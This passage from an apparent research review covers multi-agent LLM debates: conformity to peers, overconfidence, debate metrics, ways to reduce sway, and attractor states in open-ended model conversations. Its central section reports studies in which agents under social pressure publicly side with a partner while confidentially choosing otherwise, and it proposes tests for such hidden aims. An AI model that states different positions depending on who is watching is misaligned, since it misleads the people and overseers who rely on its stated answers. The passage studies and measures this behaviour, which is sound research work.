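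Exchanging reasons did not make the group more accurate than reconsidering alone. Over all 4,900 sampled questions, the majority vote was right 76.2% of the time at first and 77.35% after a second round, whether the agents reconsidered alone or read one another's full reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning used 57% more tokens, corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong.

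Debate can also make errors look better supported. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared debates among three copies of a small model with the same number of rounds in which each copy reflected alone. Debate raised the share of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Agreement among three agents is therefore weaker evidence when they have read one another's responses than when they reached the answer independently.

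For the same reason, a builder should record each agent's answer before any exchange. If ten purchasing agents all choose A in round 0, the discussion did not produce their agreement. It probably reflects a shared preference, which the builder can investigate by testing agents individually.

### Arguments and things that look like arguments

An agent that changes its answer only after reading a peer's reasons was not necessarily persuaded by them. Hao and colleagues tested this by giving an agent one peer that endorsed a wrong answer and varying the text that accompanied the endorsement. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases with no accompanying text, 78.2% with generic text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87.0% with a plausible but wrong argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 20.0%, 11.8% and 37.2%. The generic text made GPT-4o more likely to follow the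 peer and DeepSeek less likely, while the specific argument made both more likely to do so.

The levels are not typical of ordinary debates, because the researchers chose cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. The specific arguments were also longer than the generic text, so length may explain part of the difference. But the comparison is still useful for questions without right answers. If a peer's argument for offer A moves an agent no more than procedural filler of the same length does, the argument's content probably didn't persuade the agent.

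An agent's own explanation for changing its answer is weaker evidence. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer in a debate, this immediate answer matched its eventual one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when it changed its answer in solitary reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma 4 E4B. Many agents had therefore, in effect, already chosen before they wrote their explanations. The peers' arguments, which they had read by then, may still have persuaded them, but the explanations can't establish that.

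Another useful test is to change who appears to have written a message. Batra and colleagues found that the influence of identical text changed substantially when the prompt attributed it to the agent itself instead of another agent. A stated track record also affected all three models more than a professional title did. In the purchasing debate, the builder could attribute the same argument to a senior buyer in one run and a trainee in another. Since the argument is the same, any difference in the response would come from the speaker's status.

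### Debating questions of opinion

Hao and colleagues' questions all had correct answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used 50 survey questions that have none, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. In groups of two or three, agents first answered alone and then replied to one another. Some groups used only GPT-5.6 Terra, some used three GPT-5.6 models, and some used models from three developers (GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling).

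At each turn, the prompt set a friendly, neutral or hostile tone. The agent wrote a reply, rated its agreement with the message it was answering, and restated its choice and position on the original question. Only the reply went to the other agents. Qian could therefore separately measure five things that are often all called "agreement".

| What Qian measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement that agents reported | "Strongly agree" in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones |
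| Agreement that an outside model found in the replies | Matched the agents' own ratings in 81.8–92.2% of cases |
| Changes of option at a turn, in two-agent debates | 4.1–5.2% |
| Probability of the option an agent held, after a peer disagreed | Up 3.0 points for Qwen3.8-27B, down 1.3 for Inkling |
| Final option compared with the first | Unchanged in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

The tone instruction changed the agents' messages but rarely their choices. A builder who judged convergence from the messages would have seen agreement in the friendly debates and conflict in the hostile ones, although nearly all the agents kept their initial choices. However, when an agent strongly agreed with a peer's objection to its view, it usually switched. It did so every time in the two-agent debates among GPT-5.6 models and 55% of the time in those between models from different developers, though each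 figure is based on 20 cases or fewer.

Qian didn't rerun the turns without peers, so some of the few switches may have been spontaneous. That matters less here than in Hao and colleagues' experiment, because with so few switches in total, peers can't have caused many. The two experiments used different models, and Hao and colleagues kept only questions on which the agents had disagreed, which probably made the agents' answers less stable.

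The high share of unchanged options is partly due to debates in which both agents started with the same option. In the published example about university education, both agents completely disagreed with the statement from the start and argued only about the reasons. To address this, Qian ran a further experiment in which one agent was privately instructed to oppose its partner's central conclusion. Even with this sustained opposition, the partner changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the original debates.

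Arguments did weaken some agents' support for what they had written. Qian had agents rate their earlier position from 1 to 7 after reading either a peer's argument or neutral filler of about the same length. When both sides disagreed, Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument, while Inkling's rating barely changed.

Agents may stick to their answers more because they can see what they said earlier than because their views are strong. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it went on to choose an average probability of 45.9% before it had stated an answer, and 93.0% once its answer was in the prompt. Qian measured these probabilities with the model's reasoning switched off, so they may exaggerate the effect. A builder can test for it by deleting an agent's earlier answer from the record before the next round. If the agent then moves towards its peers' answers, its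 own earlier answer had been keeping it from doing so.

### Same answer, different reasons

Agents can also agree on an answer but disagree on why it is right. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but name three incompatible mechanisms. A majority vote would count this as full agreement.

Wang and Yang split each agent's reasoning into steps and matched each step to the closest one from another agent that gave the same answer. A language classifier flagged contradictions between matched steps, and a second model scored how similar they were in meaning. The debates had three agents and covered two sets of medical questions. With Qwen 2.5 72B on the more open-ended set, one round of debate cut the share of contradictory matches from 0.144 to 0.054, but similarity also fell, from 0.801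 to 0.769. Wang and Yang call this combination of fewer contradictions and less similar reasoning the consistency illusion. On the other set, which had only four options per question, the overall alignment of the agents' reasoning barely changed.

The evidence that debate reduces contradictions is weaker than the evidence that it reduces similarity. After the debate, no two agents gave the same answer to about 14% of the open-ended questions, so those questions dropped out of the comparison. When Wang and Yang gave them the worst possible scores, debate no longer produced fewer contradictions than independent answering, but the agents' reasoning was still less well aligned.

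Their remedy was a stricter format called the Grounded Debate Protocol. Each agent had to make a specific claim and give its ground, which was the medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supported it. In the debate round, each agent also had to agree with, disagree with or extend a specific claim by another agent, and give a ground for any disagreement. Agents were to change their answers only if they saw a more compelling ground or found an error in their own reasoning. Under this protocol, similarity rose during the debate from 0.836 to 0.914, and contradictions fell slightly from 0.137 to 0.127.

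With Qwen, accuracy was 2.4 points lower than in ordinary debate, and with Llama 3.3 70B it was 6 points lower, though neither difference was statistically significant. Part of the rise in similarity could come from the shared format, but removing the labels from the text reduced the effect by only 6–10%. The format also made some disagreements explicit. Among the 50 correctly answered questions with the worst-aligned reasoning, cases of conflicting premises rose from 1 to 15.

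More similar reasoning isn't always better when a decision has no right answer. Wang and Yang count different but compatible lines of reasoning as a severe failure. But if one purchasing agent chooses offer A for its price and another chooses it for its delivery date, their agreement may be more robust than if both had cited price. The agents' stated reasons are still useful because a builder can check them. "A costs 8% less than last year" is a fact about the offer, whereas "A is the balanced choice" depends on a weighting that nobody specified.

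### When both debaters expect to win

A drop in confidence might be another sign of persuasion, since an agent that meets a strong objection should become less sure of itself. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested this in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, using 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each debater defended an assigned side in three speeches and privately stated its chance of winning after each one.

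Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances should add up to 100% and average 50%. Instead, the average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. A difference in ability can't explain this, because a stronger model's higher estimate should come with a lower one from its opponent. When models debated copies of themselves, average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the prompt told them that their chance was exactly 50%, their confidence rose from 50% to 57.1%.

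In any single debate, each debater stated its chance of winning after seeing its own latest speech but not its opponent's. The two had different information and could both have had grounds for optimism, so Prasad and Nguyen go too far when they call high confidence on both sides a logical impossibility. Over many debates, though, well-calibrated debaters would have allowed for the speech they had not seen, and their average estimate should have stayed at 50%. Human college debaters were similarly overconfident in an earlier study, with an average estimate of about 65%.

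A prompt that told each debater to consider why its opponent might win limited the rise in the models' average confidence to about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, but the average stayed far above 50%.

These debaters became more confident when opposed, whereas agents in cooperative debates often give in. Much of the difference is probably due to these debaters being assigned sides and competing to win. Confidence is therefore a poor measure of persuasion, and weighting votes by it is risky. Two purchasing agents that each have an offer to defend may both report high confidence because of their roles, regardless of how good the offers are.

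### Scoring the exchange itself

A builder can look for signs of influence in a debate's record instead of rerunning the debate. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for debates on subjects such as city planning and politics. In each round *t*, an agent takes a position *x* from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A language model then scores the quality *q* of the agent's reasoning between 0 and 1.

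Engagement is the average of

*q*(*t*) · |*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − 1)|

over all agents and all rounds after the first. It is high when agents make large, well-argued changes. Responsiveness measures how often an agent moves closer to the average position that the others held in the previous round, again weighted by *q*.

To measure unequal influence, Pitre and colleagues credit an agent whenever another moves closer to its earlier position. They convert the credits into shares *p* that add up to 1 and calculate

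asymmetry = 1 − *H*(*p*) / log *A*

where *A* is the number of agents and *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are equal. Asymmetry is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if a single agent has all of it. A fourth measure, balance, penalises groups that agree in one sudden step or whose disagreement repeatedly shrinks and grows.

Suppose three agents start at 2, −1 and −1. The first moves to 0 with a reasoning score of 0.8, and the others don't move. Engagement is 0.8 × 2 / 3 = 0.53. The first agent counts as responsive because it has moved towards the others' average. The other two each have half the influence, which gives an asymmetry of 1 − log 2 / log 3 = 0.37.

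These numbers don't show whether the first agent was persuaded or gave in to a majority. Only *q* could distinguish the two, but a model that has given in can still write a good justification, as Batra and colleagues' early choices suggest. The measures are better at detecting other failures. Engagement fell by 81% when Pitre and colleagues instructed agents never to change position, and the score for evenly shared influence fell by 83% when one agent dominated.

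The researchers also had people compare 60 pairs of debates on each subject and pick the one with the better discussion. The average of the four measures matched people's choices in 70% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the subject and model. A language model judge matched them in 56% to 63%. Choosing by whether the group had reached consensus matched them in 51% to 57%, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

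Part of that advantage comes from the instructions, which told the human raters to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, much the same qualities that the formulas measure. The result still shows that the formulas track those qualities and that consensus is a poor substitute for them, but not that the better-rated debates reached better conclusions.

### Making agents harder to sway

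An agent that ignores its peers won't conform to them, but it also can't benefit when they are right. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured this tradeoff in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. They tested 23 open models on questions with known answers and recorded two rates. Resistance is how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers unanimously give a wrong one. Receptivity is how often it gives up a wrong answer when they unanimously give the right one.

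Five of the six methods Hussain and Nielbo tested required an immediate answer, and these made models more resistant only by making them less receptive. One of them, called Reflection, raised resistance by 7.9 points on a broad set of multiple-choice questions and lowered receptivity by 15.3. They had designed another prompt to avoid this trade-off. It told models to decide on the merits and favour neither the majority nor their earlier answer, but it also raised resistance and lowered receptivity.

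Having the model reason through the question before answering was a partial exception. In subjects where models could reliably work out the answer, this raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It did not raise both on harder science questions or on factual recall. Hussain and Nielbo's explanation is that reasoning helps only when it gives the model new evidence to weigh against its peers' claims.

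Hao and colleagues found the same limit. They predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and gave the top 20% a prompt that encouraged independence. In that group, harmful answer changes fell by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

Another approach controls which peers each agent reads. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller to choose these peers based on how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning were, and a second controller to adjust the randomness of the agents' replies. With Qwen3-8B, the method averaged 72.3% accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate, and used about two thirds fewer tokens. But the controllers learned from a reward for correct final answers, which isn't available when the task is to choose between suppliers.

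Qian suggests giving agents different information, tools or surroundings, but has not tested this. One purchasing agent might see the mill's delivery record and another the bakery's cash flow, so each could tell the other something new. The builder could then check whether agents change their choice when they learn a relevant fact and keep it when a colleague only repeats a preference. If agents all have the same facts and no rule for weighing them, making them resist their peers mostly preserves their initial preferences.

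## Comparing public and confidential answers to find unstated aims

To look for an unstated aim in a purchasing agent, a builder can keep the agent's colleagues in the debate and change only whether they will see its answer. If the agent backs offer A in front of a colleague and offer B in confidence, being seen probably affected its choice. Rerunning the debate without the colleagues can show that they changed the agent's answer, but not what the agent was trying to achieve by going along with them.

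In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) compared the public and confidential answers of two debating agents. They gave the agents roles and a relationship, but no instruction to agree, persuade or maximise anything. Each agent answered both ways at every turn, whereas Bito and colleagues had compared named and secret ballots in separate runs.

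### Two answers at every turn

Both agents run on the same model and take turns speaking for five rounds, without knowing the number in advance. The researchers apply social pressure to the first speaker, called the targeted agent, whose role puts it at odds with its partner.

At each turn, the harness collects a confidential survey, a confidential statement, a public survey and a public statement, in that order. Both statements begin with one of two decision labels, such as "promote" or "do not promote". The confidential prompts include a promise that the partner won't see the answer. The harness adds only the public statement to the shared history. All four outputs start from the same history, so a confidential answer can't influence the public one that follows, but it can refer to the agent's public statements from earlier rounds.

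Let *C*(*t*) be the agent's confidential output at turn *t* and *P*(*t*) its public one. The divergence is

*D*(*t*) = *d*(*C*(*t*), *P*(*t*))

where *d* measures how much two outputs differ. For decisions, *d* is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't, so an agent whose labels differ at two of its five turns has an average divergence of 40%.

The researchers wrote three scenarios, each with two versions of the social pressure:

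| Decision | Targeted agent | Partner | Past favour | Future stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote a candidate? | Manager who doubts the evidence | Senior leader sponsoring the candidate | The leader secured the manager's own promotion | The leader will help judge the manager's next promotion |
| Endorse a climate bill? | Policy director who finds its enforcement weak | Coalition chair who wants unity | The director's organisation hid its doubts, backed the chair and then received funding | The chair will help decide who gets funding |
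| Submit a manuscript now? | Early-career researcher weighing speed against rigour | Senior coauthor who wants more experiments | The coauthor publicly praised the researcher's rigour | The coauthor will lead the researcher's tenure committee |

A third condition added no context. The last two added a past event or future prospect that supported the targeted agent's role. For example, the researcher had once held back a paper for more checks, and a rival group published first. Ten models, three scenarios, five conditions and five repeats gave 750 runs. The harness could not read a survey answer in about 15% of runs, which were discarded and repeated.

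### How often the decisions differed

The targeted agent's public and confidential decisions differed in 2.8% of cases without added context, 0.5% when the context supported its role, and 39.9% when the context made agreement socially useful. In that last condition, the partner's differed in only 0.6% of cases.

The next table averages results across the two kinds of pressure. Its last two columns show how often the targeted agent's decision matched its partner's public decision.

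| Model | Decisions differed, no added context | Decisions differed, under pressure | Sided with partner publicly, under pressure | Sided with partner confidentially, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 91.3% | 98.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 78.0% | 75.3% | 9.3% |
| GLM-5 | 5.4% | 68.0% | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 63.3% | 76.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 19.3% |
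| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 20.7% | 11.3% | 17.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.3% | 17.3% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0% | 15.3% | 41.3% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.4% | 12.7% | 24.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 9.3% | 23.3% | 16.7% |

Four models account for three quarters of the divergence under pressure, and the other six have an average divergence rate of about 16%, so the overall rate of 39.9% describes few of the models well. The reported standard error of 1.3 points is also too small, because it was calculated as if the 1,500 decisions were independent, when they come from 300 conversations about the same three scenarios.

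An agent's rate of divergence can be low because it resisted the pressure or because it sided with its partner both publicly and confidentially. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly kept to its own position in public. With a future stake, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sided with its partner in a third of cases both publicly and confidentially, so its divergence was zero. Across all models, the future stake made agents side with their partners more often than the past favour did, both in public (53.3% against 44.3%) and in confidence (23.2% against 12.5%). But it produced less divergence (34.1% against 45.6%) because agents more often sided with their partners in both answers.

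A high divergence rate also doesn't always mean that visibility mattered. MiniMax M2.7 sided with its partner equally often in public and in confidence, but its decisions still differed in 17.3% of cases. Each decision is a single random draw from the model. If an agent sides with its partner with probability *p* whether or not anyone is watching, two independent draws differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 4% when *p* is 0.02 but 50% when *p* is 0.5. Pressure could therefore raise an agent's divergence rate merely by leaving it undecided. The low rate without added context doesn't rule this out, since the agents were rarely undecided there. Random draws can't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, because it sided with its partner in 98.0% of public decisions and 6.7% of confidential ones.

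The gap between the last two columns is a safer measure. On average, agents under pressure sided with their partners in 48.8% of public decisions and 17.9% of confidential ones, a gap of about 31 points. Without added context, the confidential figure was 2.5%, so pressure affected the confidential answers too.

The agreement rates also imply that in 67 of the 598 differing decisions, the agent sided with its partner only in confidence. In one of these cases, Grok 4 stressed formal criteria in public but wrote confidentially, "privately I support the promotion out of gratitude". DeepSeek V3.2 under a future stake sided with its partner only in confidence in 14 of its 16 differing decisions.

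### What else changed between the answers

The statements also differed in their reasoning. After removing the decision labels, Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues measured the statements' cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts have nearly the same meaning. It averaged 0.730 without added context and 0.660 under pressure. A language classifier estimated whether one statement implied or contradicted the other. Under pressure, implication fell from 32.7% to 15.3% of pairs, and contradiction rose from 2.1% to 19.4%. About 65% of pairs were neutral in each condition.

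The surveys had 15 items, which agents rated from −2 to 2. Public and confidential ratings differed on 35.8% of items without added context and 53.9% under pressure, but most of these differences were matters of degree. Agents switched between agreement and disagreement on only 2.6% of items without added context and 6.6% under pressure. Under pressure, agents acknowledged social and professional risks more strongly in their confidential answers, by an average of about an eighth of a point (3.2% of the scale). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shift was about two thirds of a point.

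Agents' ratings of the proposal itself were only 0.9% of the scale lower in confidence than in public. This may be partly because the items mixed favourable and unfavourable statements, so a more sceptical agent would raise some scores and lower others. But an agent can also reach two different decisions from the same assessment. In one debate about the climate bill, DeepSeek V3.2 repeatedly mentioned the missing enforcement rules in both its public and confidential statements. It treated them in public as something to fix after endorsing the bill, but in confidence as a reason not to endorse it. It weighed the same problem differently against coalition unity, much as the purchasing agent's choice depends on *w*.

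### One promotion decision, turn by turn

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues traced one promotion debate in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played both parts. The targeted agent was the manager who owed an earlier promotion to the senior leader now sponsoring the candidate.

In the first round, the manager opposed the promotion both publicly and confidentially. The manager appealed to formal standards in the public statement but already mentioned the sponsor's influence in the confidential one.

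After the sponsor argued for the candidate, the manager changed the public decision to "promote" and praised the kind of support from leaders that had been "instrumental in my own advancement". Confidentially, the manager still chose "do not promote", despite "my personal gratitude for the sponsorship", because the manager remembered earlier candidates who had skipped formal standards and then struggled.

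In the third round, the manager wrote confidentially, "I officially agreed to support the motion to preserve internal cohesion", but still doubted that the candidate was ready. The classifier now rated the public and confidential statements as mostly contradictory. In the fourth round, the manager still supported the motion publicly, citing leadership and momentum, and still objected confidentially, citing a lack of sustained, independent work.

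In the last round, the manager explained confidentially that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence". The sponsor had recommended promotion throughout, both publicly and confidentially.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues call this pattern "latent objective emergence": the decision described in an agent's output begins to centre on a social consideration, such as loyalty to a sponsor, that nobody gave the agent as an objective. The term describes only the text an agent produces, not whether the model has a goal stored inside it.

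The explanations in the third and fifth rounds are weaker evidence than the confidential answer in the second. By the third round, the model had read its own public vote in the history, next to a role description full of doubts about the candidate, and it could have inferred a motive from them as a human reader would. In the second round, the history showed only that the manager had opposed the promotion. The researchers also picked this debate for its clear pattern, and the same model's public and confidential answers never differed when the stake lay in the future.

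### Does the confidential prompt invite a different answer?

A person who hears "this is off the record" may assume that the questioner expects something new. A language model has been trained on many scenes in which someone says one thing in a meeting and another in private, so the label alone might produce a different answer.

The results without pressure count against the simplest version of this objection, because the agents received the same confidential prompt and almost always gave the same decision publicly and confidentially. But the label could still have an effect in combination with the story. A powerful sponsor and a promise of secrecy together suggest a hidden disagreement more strongly than either does alone. Testing this would have required keeping the pressure and varying the description of the confidential answer, for example by calling it a routine entry in a log that the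 partner can't read.

One of their examples shows that the label can affect the explanation without affecting the decision. When the added context supported the manager's role, Gemini 3.1 Pro opposed the promotion confidentially and described itself as "Free from the potential career risk" of contradicting the senior leader. But it had also opposed the promotion publicly, since its public and confidential decisions never differed in that condition.

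Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, varied the wording of a private question. In their groups of ten agents, three kept asserting a false answer to a factual question. The other agents gave that answer privately at 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly at only 19.7%, the reverse of the usual pattern in Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' debates. The private question had told agents to draw on both their knowledge and the discussion, so they might only have been summarising the discussion. When Huang and colleagues asked for the agents' own view instead, 86.4% of the false answers stayed the same. With this wording, the final share of false answers fell from 69.8% to 54.8% for Gemma but did not fall for Mistral.

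Researchers can also look for a suppressed view without asking the agent about it. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used questions such as which city is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out the unstated step "Spain". Scripted peers then unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as "Rome". Just as an agent was about to give in, the researchers decoded the model's internal activity and checked whether the original country was among the 100 highest-ranked words. In three of four models, it appeared there 22 to 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated country did. The fourth model showed a clear difference only when the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer.

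Ni and Zou describe their result as a represented premise, not a belief. Still, it shows that a model can state the majority's answer while computing a step towards its own, even without a promise of secrecy. But the method only works when researchers have a single word to look for, and no single word captures the balance between evidence and loyalty in a promotion decision.

### Did the prompt supply the aim?

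The prompts gave the targeted agent a reason to please its partner, though they never told it to. The director's future context included a warning that organisations that neglected unity "will likely not get funding". This warning is close to a value-laden instruction in Anagnou and Salge's classification.

Two of the role descriptions also supplied the confidential answer. One said the manager was inclined to delay the promotion if the decision rested "purely on documented evidence", and the policy director's had a similar line about the bill. A model could therefore take its confidential answer from the role description and its public answer from the added context. The director's past context was close to a script, since it described an organisation that had hidden its doubts, supported the chair and later received funding.

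Other parts of the design suggest that the prompts did not determine the result. The early-career researcher's role included reasons for both speed and rigour and stated no final inclination, yet the manuscript scenario produced the most divergence. Two of the role-supporting texts also mentioned that open dissent could damage the agent's standing, alongside the risk of criticism for supporting a bad decision. With these texts, the agents' public and confidential decisions almost never differed, so mentioning the social risk of dissent was not enough to produce divergence.

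Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues reply that none of their contexts is a reward function, and that real workplaces contain hierarchies and obligations that no designer could list in advance. That is a good reason to test for such effects. But "latent objective" is still a strong name for what they found, because the builder had written the consequence into the prompt and the model added only a weight on it.

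A more direct test is to remove the social aim from the prompt. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) simulated groups of 20 agents and instructed 16 of them to oppose a policy privately. YS also told these 16 that they "want to fit in" and that most others seemed to support the policy. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of them conformed in public. With both statements removed, 52% to 92% still did. Much of the conformity therefore didn't require an explicit wish to fit in. However, YS counted neutral remarks as conforming, so these rates are hard to compare with rates of changed votes.

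### Which answer predicts what the agent will do?

These debates led to no action on the candidate, the bill or the manuscript, so the experiment can't show whether the public or the confidential decision would better predict an action. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the confidential answer as a second output for comparison, not as the agent's real belief. They argue that the public answer matters most in practice because it enters the record and influences other people.

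Public answers also influence other agents. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, modelled groups in which an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer with probability *c*. With probability *a*, it then adopts that answer privately as well. If γ is the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents towards the correct answer, a correct minority can grow only when *c* is below

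*c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*)

With γ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, this threshold is about 0.55. If agents withhold their dissent more often than that, the group keeps its wrong answer, even if some of them would answer differently in private. When Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to withhold dissent every time, the benefit of discussion nearly disappeared. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) reports a related failure in which agents that decide correctly alone do worse together because they read ambiguous remarks as signs of a private norm that the recorded decisions don't support.

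A doubt that a model states in confidence may not affect how it acts. In an exploratory test, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) collected 672 ballots on a proposal that came with a warning of severe harm. Each ballot had a vote, a private field for ethical concerns and a public reason. Threats, a reward for silence and other pressures on what voters said produced no clear change in approval. When resources were fatally scarce, letting the models reason first raised approval by 28.7 percentage points. The share of ballots with a private concern but no moral language in the public reason also rose, by 18.8 points.

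In the purchasing agent's scenario, a builder could add that the mill's sales manager will later help decide the agent's next assignment. The builder would ask the agent to recommend an offer publicly and confidentially, sampling each answer twice from the same history. If the two public answers differ from each other as often as they differ from the confidential ones, the difference between public and confidential answers is probably random. The agent would then sign a contract, which the sales manager could see in half the runs and nobody could see in the other half. If the agent signs offer A only when the manager can see, visibility affects its actions as well as its words. If it signs A either way after privately recommending B, its confidential answer was a poor guide to what it would do.

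## Runs without a task: free conversations and simulated towns

In the debates so far, agents had to make a decision, such as whether to promote a candidate. Some builders set no task and instead invite two models to talk about anything, or give ten agents a town, a role each and a list of possible actions. These runs still settle into patterns, which could come from the models, from how the agents affect one another, or from details of the set-up that the builder didn't think of as instructions.

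### Thirty turns about anything

The 2026 forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* catalogues conversations between two copies of the same model, both given the instruction "You are a helpful assistant". Each conversation began with one of five openings, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want", and ran for 30 turns. Each frontier model tended towards its own kind of ending, which was roughly the same for all five openings.

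Copies of GPT-5.2 designed systems. In one conversation, they wrote a "Growth Contract" for career planning, revised it through numbered versions and asked each other for details of their jobs. Copies of Grok drifted into word salad. Claude Opus 4.5 got less stuck than the others. In one conversation, its two copies analysed each other's self-awareness, agreed they had finished, then exchanged blank messages until one wrote that the silence had become another loop.

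All five openings invite the models to talk about anything, so similar endings don't prove that the opening is irrelevant. An opening on a specific subject is a better test. When the opening was about climbing, GPT-5.2 began with ordinary questions about bouldering and moved on to how gyms grade their routes. The two copies polished a one-line explanation of gym grades, then sent it back and forth unchanged.

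Forbidding the pattern only partly worked. One prompt forbade GPT-5.2 to do nine things, including designing frameworks, numbering versions and making decision trees. The conversation began with why busy days can feel unsatisfying, but by turn 22 one copy was asking the other to pick two words from a menu so that it could prescribe a ten-minute exercise. Three conversations about climbing, run with the same prohibitions, stayed on topic but came to resemble fault diagnosis, with the copies tracing which shift of foot or hip caused a slip.

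The instruction to be helpful may explain some of this. Two assistants without a user have nobody to help, and GPT-5.2's requests for job details are what an assistant would normally ask a customer. The same default may have led models playing hotel guests to act as hotel staff in Shekkizhar and colleagues' negotiations. But the drift continued when one copy played a user. A Grok pair went from spreadsheet tips to all-caps bulletins about fantasy football and video-game bosses, and a Claude pair said goodbye turn after turn.

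The format also makes loops more likely. Each reply becomes part of the next prompt and nothing else enters the conversation, so a slight habit can build up. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first. Repeated text tends to produce more repetition, as the list of identical answers did in Zhu and colleagues' conformity tests. The harness kept requesting replies until turn 30, so models had to continue even after saying goodbye.

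The post suggests another cause, which is that a long, strange conversation may take a model so far from its fine-tuning that it falls back on the habits of a base model. A further test used saved versions of OLMo, an open model, from different stages of training. At one point in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers, every conversation became a word-for-word loop. After training on preferred answers, the copies produced programming tutorials and a fantasy story whose plot kept advancing. Early in reinforcement learning they discussed physics and gene editing, but later four of five conversations shrank to short meditative phrases. The loops came and went during training, so more fine-tuning didn't steadily make them rarer. Each version had only about five conversations, so only large differences like these are informative.

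### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

Anthropic had described one such ending in its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, calling it a "spiritual bliss" attractor. Two copies of Claude would move from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to spiritual language, symbols or silence. Bowman and Fish discussed it in the interview *Claude Finds God*, which opens with a sample: "all gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn". Conversations also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the models had specific jobs or roles.

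Conversations between later Claude models end differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports on 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the bliss ending in 32% of conversations, but no model from the 4.5 generation onwards did. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly talked about whether its statements were a performance, and 57% of its conversations dwindled to single emojis. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the two copies couldn't stop. The attractor therefore depends on the model version, so a builder who upgrades the model has to look for it again.

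The first message can also suggest the subject. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* reproduces a long conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a Chinese model. The first message introduced Kimi as "another LLM" and mentioned that a human was curious what the two would discuss, so it contained almost no subject other than their own nature. The models began with the nature of consciousness and moved on to increasingly ornate metaphors, including one about melting intellectual snowflakes.

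### Different partners, unequal influence

When two different models talk, they can develop something that neither produces alone. In the forum post, Claude Sonnet and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote a covenant to honour it. Sonnet eventually warned that they were only repeating their own output. Grok agreed, but the conversation still ended with the two models passing the same few symbols back and forth.

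*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) studied such pairings under controlled conditions. Seven models debated 20 controversial topics with minimal prompting, against copies of themselves and against one another. The researchers converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and tracked how the embeddings changed over each conversation. They also recorded the positions the models took and had a language model rate the style of the messages.

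Conversations between copies of the same model moved towards a region that depended more on the model than on the topic. Conversations between two different models usually ended between those models' regions, but often closer to one. Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly towards its own region, and they picked up traits such as commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved especially easily towards its partner's region.

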